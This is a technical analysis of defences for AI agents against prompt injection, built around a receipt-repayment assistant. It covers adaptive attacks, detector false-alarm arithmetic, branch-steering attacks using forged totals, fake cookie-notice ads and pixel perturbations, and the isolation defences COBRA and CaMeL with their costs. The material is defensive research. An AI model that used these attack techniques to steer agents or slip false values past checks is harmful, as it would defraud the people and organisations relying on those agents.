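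The problem persists in more recent models. Chen and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each task, in which it started with the original injection and revised it using feedback from the target agent. The original injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4.0 per cent of tasks, and the revised ones in 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95 per cent against Kimi K2. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. It resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66 per cent at the largest budget. These figures are for agents, but many detectors are also language models and probably share the weakness.

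Testing still often omits such attackers. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector benchmark released in September, uses only attacks that receive no feedback. Even a test with an adaptive attacker can mislead if the attacker never begins to learn. *RAISED* (2026) reports an automated attack on its own defence in which almost no attempts earned any reward, so the attack program had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. Exact checks need adversarial testing too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attacks that forge provenance labels, probe the rules for side channels, or persuade the person who approves exceptions.

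Nasr and colleagues' search program saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas someone who emails receipts learns only whether the money arrives. The finance office can keep feedback scarce by sending the same neutral reply whichever check failed and by limiting repeated submissions. These measures help less if the office uses a public detector, because an attacker can download a copy and practise on it.

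### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even if attackers don't adapt, most of a detector's alarms will be false when attacks are rare. Suppose an expense service receives 10,000 images a day, one of them malicious, and its detector catches 95 per cent of malicious images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, the service holds 0.95 malicious images and 0.01 × 9,999 = 99.99 harmless ones, so only about one of the 101 images it holds is a real attack.

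In general, if r is the share of images that are malicious, t the share of those that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, then

P(malicious | alarm) = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

With these numbers, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.94 per cent. Even a perfect catch rate would raise it only to 0.99 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent, or roughly one in 10,500 harmless images. Confirming a rate below 0.01 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 harmless images with no false alarms.

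Published false alarm rates are often much higher than 1 per cent. The lowest rate that Chen and colleagues measured was 1.35 per cent. It came from BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model they trained for detection, when it read the HTML of web pages. The version for screenshots raised false alarms more than four times as often. The table applies AVERT's rate and some of Chen and colleagues' rates to the 9,999 harmless images.

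| Detector and material | False alarm rate (%) | Harmless images held per day |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, web page text | 3.8 to 4.8 | 377 to 484 |
| AVERT, answers about clean images | 5.2 | 520 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshots | 6.1 | 608 |
| GPT-6 Astra, web page text | 13.8 to 15.1 | 1,382 to 1,510 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, screenshots | 28.1 | 2,808 |

Receipts might cause fewer false alarms than these web pages, which contain many legitimate buttons and instructions. A company needs harmless inputs in its test set to find out, and *MPIDetector* (2026) notes that existing datasets typically leave them out. Some researchers fix the false alarm rate in advance and then measure how many attacks the detector catches. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for screenshots, sets this rate at 5 per cent, which would mean 500 needless holds a day here.

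Requiring two detectors to agree before holding a result would mean fewer holds. If each had a 1 per cent false alarm rate and their mistakes were independent, only one harmless image a day would trigger both, and they would still catch about 90 per cent of attacks. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the same image, such as a receipt with a large red stamp, may confuse both.

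The value of an alarm also depends on where and when it occurs. A finance office with 40 receipts a week and a 1 per cent false alarm rate would get one false alarm about every two and a half weeks and could easily investigate it. If an attacker sent the large service 100 malicious images in one day, the same detector would hold about 194 images, nearly half of them real attacks, so a sudden rise in alarms is more informative than any single alarm.

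If the large service held every flagged image, its reviewers would spend a lot of time to find one attack. It could instead restrict how flagged images are used. If a flagged receipt's total has passed the exact checks, the service could still make a repayment below a lower limit, say 50 euros, while keeping the transcription out of the context of any model with tools. It would then hold only the flagged receipts above that limit.

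## When the reader reports something false

The planner never reads the image, but its plan still acts on whatever the image reader reports. Suppose a taxi ride cost 48 euros and the reader returns 480.00. The answer is a well-formed amount below the 500-euro maximum, and the search of earlier claims finds no match. The interpreter therefore prepares a repayment of 480 euros without departing from the plan.

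In branch steering, a false answer from the reader leads the system down a harmful path in its own plan. The answer may decide which path the program takes, or only fill in a value along it. For example, if a claimant resubmits last month's receipt and the reader reports a new date, the search finds no earlier claim, so the program prepares a second repayment instead of stopping.

The false total may be on the receipt itself, or an instruction or tiny pixel changes in the image may have misled the reader. An employee who compares the receipt with the repayment would catch the reader's mistake, but not a good forgery.

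### Why a fixed plan is not enough

Control-flow integrity guarantees that the image cannot change the plan. It does not limit the reader's answers, so an attacker who controls the reader can pick the answer that leads the plan to the result most useful to the attacker. Data-flow integrity requires the plan's outcome to stay within what the user authorised, whatever the reader answers. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines data-flow integrity for agents in much the same way, covering the values in a payment as well as the choice of path.

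The term is older than language models. Castro, Costa and Harris (2006), in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*, describe a C program that waits until a user has logged in and then sets a variable called `authenticated`. An oversized network packet can overwrite that variable, so the program treats the attacker as logged in. The program has run only its own instructions, in an order its code allows, so a check on control flow doesn't detect the attack. The remedy is to work out in advance which instructions may write each variable, and to check at every read that one of them wrote the current value.

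That remedy would not catch the false total, because the image reader is the component that is supposed to supply the total. For an agent, somebody also has to state which values the user would accept. The employee who asked for the repayments presumably wanted them to match the claimants' true costs, but no program can recover those from a forged image. Software can only enforce a substitute rule, such as "at most 60 euros for a taxi, paid to the claimant's own account".

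*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily attackers can change a value without changing the action. The researchers tested agents that call typed tools on 144 pairs of tasks, with an attack in one task of each pair. The attacker's text supplied a false recipient, amount or other argument for a call that the user wanted. The table gives the results for the model Qwen3.6-27B.

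| Defence | Attacks succeeding (%) | Tasks completed without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 90.3 |
| MELON | 79.2 | 86.8 |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0 | 82.6 |

MELON helps little because it looks for tool calls that the user's request doesn't explain, and here the user did request the call. AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own defence, sets which sources may determine which facts before it examines a call's arguments. It then traces each argument to its evidence and blocks the call if the evidence comes from the wrong source. This would stop an account number on a receipt from reaching a payment, but not a false total, because a receipt is the proper source for the amount.

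### Checking the reader against a second source

An obvious response is to check the reader's answer before using it. Foerster and colleagues tested two such safeguards on agents that operate a web browser. Their main attack was an advertisement containing a fake cookie notice. Plans for web tasks usually include a step that finds a cookie notice and clicks to dismiss it, so when the reader mistook the advertisement for a real notice, the agent clicked it as planned and went to the attacker's site.

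One safeguard compared the reader's answer with the Document Object Model (DOM), the structure that lists a page's elements and their text. A separate model received the DOM, the instruction and the location the reader had chosen. If the fake cookie notice is a simple image advertisement, the DOM labels the area as advertising, which can expose the fake. But some advertising formats let the advertiser supply page code, so the comparison fails because the attacker controls both the image and the DOM's description of it as a cookie notice.

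The other safeguard added a vision model from a different company, which examined the screenshot and the reader's answer. It had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones. It also missed an attack that changed pixels in an advertisement to make the reader choose the wrong link elsewhere on the page. The reader was supposed to find a database of natural products, but it chose the link for a particular drug and explained that the drug counted as a natural product. Neither safeguard flagged the answer, because the link was genuine and the explanation plausible, even though the researchers had set both to favour security over usefulness.

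| Safeguard | Fake cookie notices caught | False alarms, browser tasks | False alarms, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 17 |
| Page structure and second vision model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 17 |

The catch rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested the page-structure check on the simpler advertisement and the combination on the harder one. The samples are also small, and the false alarms accumulated over up to five attempts at each task. Still, the checkers stopped more than a third of the browser tasks, even though they had instructions to look only for attacks in advertising banners. Almost every false alarm was about a genuine cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues conclude that broader instructions would catch more kinds of attack but stop even more legitimate work.

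These safeguards would help less with receipts. A photograph has no underlying structure to compare it with, and a second vision model can catch a misled reader but not a forged total. Fraud is also easier with receipts because the plan already pays the claimant, so a dishonest claimant needs only one false answer, the amount. On a screen, Foerster and colleagues estimate that a fraudulent transfer would require at least two consistent false answers, such as one for the recipient and one for the confirmation button.

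### Limits attached to each branch

COBRA, which Zingrillo and colleagues released in October 2026, limits what the system can do with the reader's answer rather than checking whether the answer is true. The planner sets these limits before any component reads untrusted content, and ordinary software enforces them on the agent's web requests and tool calls.

It builds on an idea for browser agents from *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025). A click has no fixed meaning, but it makes the browser send the site's server a request that identifies the operation and usually includes its details. A program that intercepts the request can enforce a rule such as "check out only if the total is below 50 dollars". The program needs a site description, which lists the requests the site accepts and what each one does.

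ceLLMate judges each request separately and doesn't follow the agent's progress through the task. COBRA ties its limits to the branches of a plan:

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from site and tool descriptions that the user has approved. COBRA stores a hash of each description and asks for approval again if it changes.
2. Ordinary code lists the program's actions and branches, along with the value that decides each branch.
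3. The planner's model attaches limits to each branch. They specify which sites, operations and tools the program may use there, and which values it may send.
4. The program starts. The image reader answers each question in the declared form or reports that it can't see the information, and the interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch.
5. COBRA activates the limits for that branch and combines them with the limits of any branch that contains it. When the program leaves the branch, its permissions expire.
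6. Two proxies, programs that relay the agent's web requests and tool calls, compare each one with the active limits and block it if it doesn't comply.

If a limit permits 40 dollars in a price field, the proxy blocks a request with 80, whatever the reader has reported. However, a limit may depend on a value that the program learns while it runs. If the limit were "the amount must equal the total on the receipt" and the reader reported a false total, the proxy would allow a request for that false amount. COBRA's planner is therefore supposed to take security-critical values from the user or from a source the user has authorised.

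### How COBRA performed

Zingrillo and colleagues also built STEER-Bench, a branch-steering benchmark with 101 tasks, from bank transfers to changes in medical doses. Some tasks have several versions, which gives 199 attack cases and 138 harmless runs. An attack counts as successful if the environment's records show that the specified harm occurred.

The researchers could run 74 of the attacks on other agents. Of these, 67 (90.5 per cent) succeeded against an ordinary agent, which looks at the screen before choosing each action, and 65 (87.8 per cent) succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA, which writes its whole branching plan in advance. No attack succeeded against COBRA in the 199 cases. COBRA kept 97 per cent of CaMeL-NOVA's performance on harmless tasks, and it wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of the 138 runs.

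To find out which parts of COBRA mattered, the researchers divided the attacks into nine groups, each aimed at one protection. They then reran each group with that protection switched off.

| Protection switched off | Attack cases | Attacks succeeding without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on values in web requests | 26 | 100 |
| Limits on sites and operations | 24 | 100 |
| Checks on tool calls | 15 | 67 |
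| Shared limits across web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100 |
| Rules about which sources may supply a value | 33 | 55 |
| Detection of changed site or tool descriptions | 5 | 80 |
| Separation of planning from reading | 9 | 67 |
| Expiry of permissions after a branch | 10 | 100 |
| Combination of limits in nested branches | 5 | 80 |
| All groups | 199 | 87.4 |

Where the figure is below 100 per cent, another protection still blocked some of the attacks. The results are good evidence that none of the nine protections is redundant, but weaker evidence about attacks in general, because the defence's designers also designed the attacks and matched them to its parts. The comparison with CaMeL-NOVA also favours COBRA, because CaMeL-NOVA runs without the policies that CaMeL normally applies to tool calls. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL and FIDES can enforce the same restrictions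 on typed tools if someone writes equivalent policies.

Benchmarks from other researchers provide a more independent test. WASP, which tests web agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit, has 21 attacks. Without site descriptions, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. It blocked the five attacks that sent data to another site, but all 14 that misused the site the agent was already using succeeded. In one of the 14, the user wanted to comment on a GitLab issue, but the attack tried to add an access key to a software project. Both requests went to GitLab, so a list of permitted sites could not distinguish them. With site descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19 of these attacks. The other two changed only the meaning of a comment the user had asked for, which COBRA cannot check.

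COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks across WASP and three other published benchmarks. The other 23 were of kinds the researchers do not claim it stops. Its protection on the web depends heavily on site descriptions, which few websites publish, so the researchers wrote a program that explores a site and drafts a description. The drafts included every operation needed for 18 of 25 browser tasks that involved a website.

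### Who writes the limits

COBRA's proxies enforce the planner's limits exactly, including any mistakes. To measure these mistakes, Zingrillo and colleagues chose 30 STEER-Bench cases and wrote down the correct limits by hand before running COBRA. The planner's limits gave the right decision on every test operation in 28 cases. In one of the other two cases, the limits blocked something the user had authorised, and in the other they allowed something the user hadn't authorised.

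That one permissive error matters more for security than the zero on STEER-Bench, because an attacker who finds such an error can use it again. With only 30 cases, the true rate of permissive errors could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 17 per cent. A system can make such an error and still get a perfect benchmark score, because a benchmark attack attempts one particular harm, which may not be the one that the faulty limit allows.

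Models can do much worse at similar work. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examines models that translate written access policies into code. When a model had only one attempt, 62.5 per cent of the rules that should have denied access were wrong, often because the code never denied anything. Such code can still compile and look complete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticises existing agent defences for usually leaving this translation to a model whose output nobody validates.

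Choosing a rule seems easier than writing one. In ceLLMate, website developers write the possible rules, and a model selects the ones that fit the user's task and fills in details such as the maximum price. Meng and colleagues found that leading models did this with over 94 per cent accuracy. The finance office can avoid the risk of a model making a mistake here, because its plan hardly changes from week to week and an employee can write the limits once and have a colleague check them.

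### What the limits cannot check

Some important values never appear in a request. A shop's checkout request may contain only item numbers, while the price appears on the screen. COBRA then has to rely on the reader for the price, and an advertisement or customer review may display a false one. The receipt assistant's `prepare_repayment` does include the amount, so a proxy can compare it with a limit. But the proxy can't check whether the amount matches the actual taxi fare.

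Free text is another gap, as in the two remaining WASP attacks. A proxy can check that a comment is going to the right page, but not that the comment is polite or true.

COBRA also monitors only web requests and tool calls. An email program may send messages through SMTP, the standard protocol for outgoing mail, and a desktop program may write directly to the disk. Neither action passes through the proxies. A tool's operator can also cause harm that the proxies don't detect. In 13 cases from the MCPTox benchmark, a compromised server received exactly the call the user wanted and did something else with it.

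Finally, the proxies check each call separately and don't count calls, so a program could make the same permitted payment twice. This could happen without an attacker if the payment tool completed a repayment, its confirmation got lost, and the plan then tried again through the on-screen form. Zingrillo and colleagues did not test this case. The finance office could give every claim a unique number and have the payment system refuse a second payment for the same number.

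### A payment cap and a fixed payee

For the taxi receipt, the limits on the repayment branch could look like this:

```
tool:       prepare_repayment only
account:    claimant.account, from company records
amount:     at most 60 euros, from the company's taxi rules
trip total: at most 150 euros, counted by the payment system
```

The plan already takes the account from company records, and the limit enforces that choice. The 60-euro cap blocks the false total of 480 euros, but it would also hold a genuine 75-euro fare until an employee approved it. A false total of 59 euros still passes. If the true cost is t and the cap is c, a false amount can add at most c − t to one repayment. For the 48-euro ride, that is 12 euros, compared with 452 euros under the general 500-euro maximum.

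The limit on the trip total is necessary because a claimant could send ten false taxi receipts for 60 euros each. Payment companies already offer similar controls. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that lets an agent pay one particular seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. The token stops working when payments reach that maximum, according to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*. In Stripe's design, the agent sets the maximum to the transaction total. If that total came from the receipt, a false total would raise the cap, so the finance office has to take its caps from its own rules and records.

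Forgers may already be keeping their totals below such caps. *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 1,471 fake receipts made with AI averaged about 100 dollars, compared with 182 dollars for older fakes made from templates. The data come from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief says that forgers deliberately choose amounts small enough for automatic approval. He adds that fakes are still an extremely small share of all receipts.

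A convincing forgery below the cap passes every check on the image, so detecting it requires evidence from outside the image. PYMNTS recommends matching receipts with card transactions. The finance office can't do this for visiting speakers who pay for their own taxis, because it can't see their card records. It could instead book the taxis itself or give each speaker a virtual card for the trip.

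## What isolation costs

Isolation adds model calls and waiting time, and it stops an agent from finishing some tasks it could otherwise do. These effects vary greatly with the task. For the receipt assistant, the extra cost is probably a few cents per receipt at most, whereas one isolated agent that operated a desktop computer used nearly 30 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

### Where the time goes

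The time for one receipt goes on decoding, planning, reading, checking and any retries. These don't simply add up, because some of them can run at the same time. The confined process can decode attachments while the planner writes its plan, since neither needs the other's output. Once the pixels are fixed, separate readers can answer separate questions in parallel. An injection detector can examine the image alongside them, even though its verdict counts last. The total time is then roughly

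T = max(P, D) + max(nR, G) + K

Here P is the time for planning, D for decoding, resizing and hashing, R for the slowest reader, G for the detector, and K for the exact checks and tool calls. The number of readings, n, is 1, or 2 if the first answer has the wrong form.

The estimates below assume 20 seconds for planning, 2 for decoding, 12 for reading, 8 for the detector, and 1 for the checks and tool calls. Only the reading time is close to a measured value. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 took 12.2 seconds per bank cheque. The first receipt takes 20 + 12 + 1 = 33 seconds. Later receipts reuse the plan and take 2 + 12 + 1 = 15 seconds each, or 27 if the reader has to try again. Because each receipt has its own reader, the assistant can also process several at once.

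The interpreter can store each answer under the image's hash, together with the question and the reader's version. If the same pixels arrive again, it skips the reader and the detector, which cuts the time from 15 seconds to 3. It still has to repeat the comparison with company records, because an identical image may be a second claim for the same expense. Caching will rarely help with receipts, since nearly every photograph is new. It would help an assistant that reads every attachment, where the same company logo appears repeatedly.

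Storing the plan is more useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends keeping plans for repeated requests, such as expense reports, and replacing model calls with ordinary parsers where the data has a fixed structure. In internal tests, together these cut tokens and delay by up to 50 per cent. The paper also suggests putting 100 receipts into one prompt to save on the cost per call. The receipt assistant shouldn't do this, because it needs a new reader for every image.

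### One receipt at current prices

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one of the strongest current models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to a week with 40 receipts. All the token counts are assumptions, including the 1,500 tokens for each image.

| Part | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per receipt (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
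| Plan, shared by 40 receipts | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| Reader, asked for total and date together | 1,700 | 80 | 1.68 |
| Injection detector | 2,000 | 50 | 1.80 |
| Second reading for 5 per cent of receipts | 1,700 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 3.72 |

The whole week costs about $1.50, plus a little computing time for the decoder and the exact checks, which use no model. Asking for the total and the date in separate calls, as in the plan for the week's receipts, would send the image twice and raise the reader's cost from 1.68 to 3.04 cents. Letting the reader write 500 tokens of reasoning before it answers would add 2 cents. It would also take longer and use more energy. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that both rise roughly in proportion to the output tokens a defence adds.

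Isolation accounts for less than half of the 3.72 cents. An undefended assistant also has to read the receipt, and its owner might want a detector too. The assistant must also write its own tool calls, and three calls of 80 tokens each would cost 0.96 cents. The isolated design's interpreter makes those calls without a model, so for a task this regular, the isolated design could be cheaper than an ordinary agent.

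### How often the planner runs

Measured overheads are much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues counted tokens on 17 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in real desktop applications. The dollar figures exclude the main vision model, which ran on the researchers' own machines, so the undefended agent's reported cost is zero.

| Agent | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Tokens relative to no defence | Bill per task ($) |
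|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.80 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 2.95 | 0.46 | 1.88 | 0.32 |
| CaMeL-NOVA with page-structure check | 8.44 | 0.61 | 4.99 | 0.68 |
| CaMeL-NOVA with page-structure check and second vision model | 10.93 | 0.98 | 6.57 | 1.08 |
| FIDES version | 51.72 | 1.87 | 29.6 | 4.47 |

The gap between 1.88 and 29.6 comes mainly from how often the planner runs. CaMeL-NOVA calls it once per attempt, to write the whole plan. The FIDES version calls it before every step and sends it the full history each time. If each step adds a tokens to that history, then over k steps the planner reads

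a(1 + 2 + … + k) = ak(k + 1)/2

That comes to 861a for 41 steps, the average number of tool calls in a CaMeL-NOVA plan. It is only 21a for the six calls that the receipt plan makes per receipt, so planning one step at a time would be affordable if each receipt had its own session. Putting all 40 receipts into one session would take 240 steps and 28,920a. Prompt caching would reduce the bill for this repetition, but not the token count. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million input tokens that it has recently processed, a fortieth of the normal price.

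The ratio of 1.88 can overstate the cost of isolation because it includes retries. The defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, while the undefended agent apparently had one. The ratio can also understate the cost because it counts all tokens equally, although CaMeL-NOVA's long plans consist of expensive output tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, without caching, the same token counts would make CaMeL-NOVA 2.8 times as expensive as no defence.

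Checking the reader with other models costs more than isolating it. The two checks in the most heavily guarded version of CaMeL-NOVA accounted for 71 per cent of its cost. The receipt assistant avoids most of this expense by using exact rules.

### Overheads on other tasks

The original CaMeL, which works with typed tools, also added substantial overhead. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, found a much larger overhead on the same benchmark. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL took an average of 165.5 seconds per task, against 11.5 without a defence, and used more than ten times as many input tokens. With Llama 3.3, it took 105.4 seconds, against 14.2. The *AttriGuard* runs were under attack, and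 the figures are averages, which a few very long runs can raise without affecting the median.

Other defences that restrict what an agent can do vary widely in how much they slow it down. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that agents with three of these defences took 1.2, 3.7 and 7.3 times as long to run as the undefended agent. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, conclude from a survey of the field that tracking information flow is often too slow for agents that have to respond quickly. A one-minute delay is acceptable when processing a batch of weekly repayments but may be too long for a customer at a hotel desk.

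Masking untrusted parts of a web page costs less, because the agent still sees the rest of the page and calls the isolated model only when it needs something hidden. On the ten purpose-built websites, Nikolić and colleagues found that the median cost per task was between 1.05 and 1.84 times that of an undefended agent, depending on the model and on whether the task required untrusted content. They calculated these costs at May 2026 prices, including prompt caching. About 15 per cent of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter on the page. For example, it used a site's filter instead of scrolling through a long list.

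### Tasks that isolation loses

An isolated planner can't adapt to content it doesn't receive, so some tasks fail. In the *AttriGuard* tests without attacks, CaMeL completed 38.0 per cent of tasks with Gemini, compared with 57.6 per cent for the undefended agent. With Llama, the figures were 37.0 and 59.8 per cent.

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains "up to 57%" of a leading model's performance on OSWorld. To get this figure, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 once without isolation, with a limit of 15 steps, and it solved 109 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically. They then gave only those 109 tasks to CaMeL-NOVA, with Claude as the reader. CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 (28.4 per cent) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9 per cent) within five attempts.

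Choosing the tasks this way makes CaMeL-NOVA look worse by comparison. The undefended agent scores 100 per cent on them by definition, although it would probably fail some if it tried again, and CaMeL-NOVA gets no credit for tasks that only it could solve. Allowing five attempts makes CaMeL-NOVA look better than it would in practice. The benchmark resets the computer after each attempt and recognises a success automatically. A finance office can do neither, and a failed attempt may already have sent a payment, so 28.4 per cent is the more realistic figure for such an office.

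Retries also explain an apparent gain with a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Without isolation, it solved 60 of the 339 tasks with one attempt at each. As the reader in CaMeL-NOVA, with a separate planner, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three.

### Equal and unequal models

Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA, which adds limits to each branch of the plan, in a fairer comparison. COBRA and an ordinary agent both had up to five attempts at the same 361 desktop tasks. Each row of the table shows which model operates the computer, and the last two columns differ in which model writes COBRA's plan.

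| Model | Ordinary agent (%) | COBRA, same model plans (%) | COBRA, GPT-5 plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-5 | 51.0 | 38.8 | – |
| kimi-k2.5 | 42.1 | 25.5 | – |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5 | – | 36.8 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 23.8 | – | 32.4 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 30.7 | – | 33.2 |

With the same model in both roles, Sonnet-5 completed about a quarter fewer tasks under COBRA, and kimi-k2.5 about two-fifths fewer. Sonnet-5 completed 14 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, down from 35, perhaps because the next step in these tasks often depends on what is in the cells. But it completed 18 of 23 tasks in VS Code, a code editor, up from 14.

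The gains in the last three rows do not show that isolation improves an agent, because GPT-5 planned for COBRA but not for the ordinary agent. In a small test of 20 tasks, UI-TARS completed four as an ordinary agent. Within COBRA, it completed two when it wrote the plans itself and six when GPT-5 wrote them. GPT-5's planning also helped OpenCUA-32B less than it helped the smaller OpenCUA-7B. Without results for GPT-5 as an ordinary agent, there is no way to tell how much isolation reduced performance in these three rows.

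Pairing a strong planner with a small reader saves money. GPT-5 used an average of 73,000 tokens per task for planning and writing the limits, and UI-TARS used 258,000 as the reader. This cost $0.33 per task, excluding the researchers' own hardware, which ran UI-TARS. Using Sonnet-5 in both roles took 219,000 tokens and cost $0.63, compared with $0.29 for the ordinary agent. Using kimi-k2.5 in both roles took 99,000 tokens and cost $0.13, compared with $0.08. These comparisons overstate the cost of isolation because the ordinary agents' costs are for one attempt, while COBRA's are for up to five. Writing the limits added 9 per cent to the tokens with GPT-5 and UI-TARS, and 15 to 19 per cent with the other two models.

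An office that can't retry a task can pay for more planning instead. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, COBRA completed 133 tasks within five attempts but only 78 on the first. Zingrillo and colleagues had GPT-5 write five plans and merge them into one program with more fallbacks. This raised first-attempt successes to 105, or 29 per cent of the tasks, and the cost to $0.59 per task.

### From desktops to single images

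These results don't transfer directly to the receipt assistant. Much of a desktop planner's overhead, and many of its failures, come from planning for every screen that might appear. The receipt plan makes six calls per receipt, with one simple branch, and the office can reuse it every week, so isolation should cause far fewer failed tasks. The main risk is a misread amount, which desktop benchmarks don't measure.

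Patel and colleagues measured something closer to this by having models extract the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 synthetic cheques, with no isolation and no attacks. The fine-tuned models had trained on about 3,000 similar cheques and ran on a single graphics processor.

| Reader | Seconds per cheque | All four fields correct (%) | Answers in unusable form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 41.7 | 0 |
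| GPT-4.1 | 12.2 | 45.4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 3.5 | 88.9 | 0 |
| SmolVLM2-256M, fine-tuned | 1.6 | 22.4 | 30.7 |

The commercial models read amounts fairly well but often returned every date-like string on the cheque. A typed field that accepts a single date would prevent that, though the model could still choose the wrong one. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Based on the last column, nearly a third of receipts would need a second reading with the smallest model.

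A small fine-tuned reader is fast and accurate and can run on the company's own machines, but it may fail on unfamiliar layouts. When Patel and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 400 cheques in an Indian style, its score for correct fields fell from 0.98 to 0.59 out of 1. It gave the same date for all 400, which the researchers traced to training records that were all from 2024. Receipts from strangers vary at least as much as cheques, so a small reader may fail on them too.

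Simpler tools can be much faster on documents with a known layout. *AI-BAAM* (2025) extracted key details from bank statements in an average of 0.01 seconds by matching templates, while a cloud text-recognition service took about 3 seconds and a more elaborate document reader took 34 to 45 seconds. Templates could work for receipts the office sees every week from the same taxi company, but not for a receipt from an unknown restaurant.

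None of these measurements shows the effect of isolation alone on a single image. Measuring that would require running the same receipts through the same model with and without isolation, with one attempt per receipt in each setup, and comparing the time, the cost, the number of wrong amounts and the number of genuine receipts held.

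## Human review and the loss of automation

Token prices don't include the time people spend checking the system's work. In the receipt assistant, a person can approve the plan before any component opens an image, examine a result that the release check has held, or confirm the repayment at the end. Each of these steps reduces the automation that the assistant was supposed to provide.

### Three decisions for a person

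| Decision | What the person sees | What they can catch | What they will miss | How long the system waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The steps, the tools and the limits on payments | An unnecessary tool, an account from the wrong source, a missing cap | Anything about a particular receipt | A few minutes, once for each new plan |
| Examining a held result | The fixed image, the reader's answer and the reason for the hold | A misread total, a visible instruction, a date that doesn't fit | A good forgery | About two minutes of work plus time in the queue, for that receipt only |
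| Confirming the repayment | The payee, account and amount, ideally beside the receipt | A wrong payee, a strange amount, a repeated payment | A plausible false amount | Until somebody responds, for every repayment |

The sender of a receipt can't influence the plan's approval, because no component has read the receipt yet. In the other two decisions, an outsider has supplied part of what the reviewer sees. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers may exploit this, and suggest showing where each piece of data came from. The interpreter's provenance tags already contain that information, so the screen could show "48.00 euros, read from an outsider's photograph" next to "account, from company records".

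The screen should also describe what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. Someone who approves a command to run a script, for example, also approves whatever code is in the script.

### The daily workload

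The large expense service receives 10,000 images a day, one of them malicious, and its detector holds about 101 for review. At an assumed two minutes each, these take 3.4 hours to check, and the reviewer spends all but two minutes on harmless images. The detector still saves a lot of work, because checking every image would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts.

Receipts wait for review much longer than the review itself takes. If one person clears the queue once a day, the average wait is about half a day. Claimants may not notice that delay, but a guest at a hotel desk would.

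The table shows how the load changes with the detector's false alarm rate. In the last column, the service reviews only flagged receipts above 50 euros, assumed to be one in five, and pays the smaller ones if they pass the exact checks.

| False alarm rate (%) | Images held per day | Time to review all of them | Time to review only those above 50 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 22 minutes | 4 minutes |
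| 1 | 101 | 3.4 hours | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 501 | 16.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 15 | 1,501 | 50 hours | 10 hours |

At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, skipping human review of the small receipts saves 2.7 hours a day. If a reviewer costs 30 euros an hour, reviewing them would cost 81 euros a day and prevent, on average, less than one wrong payment of at most 50 euros. That calculation relies on a cap on each claimant's total, like the trip limit for taxi receipts.

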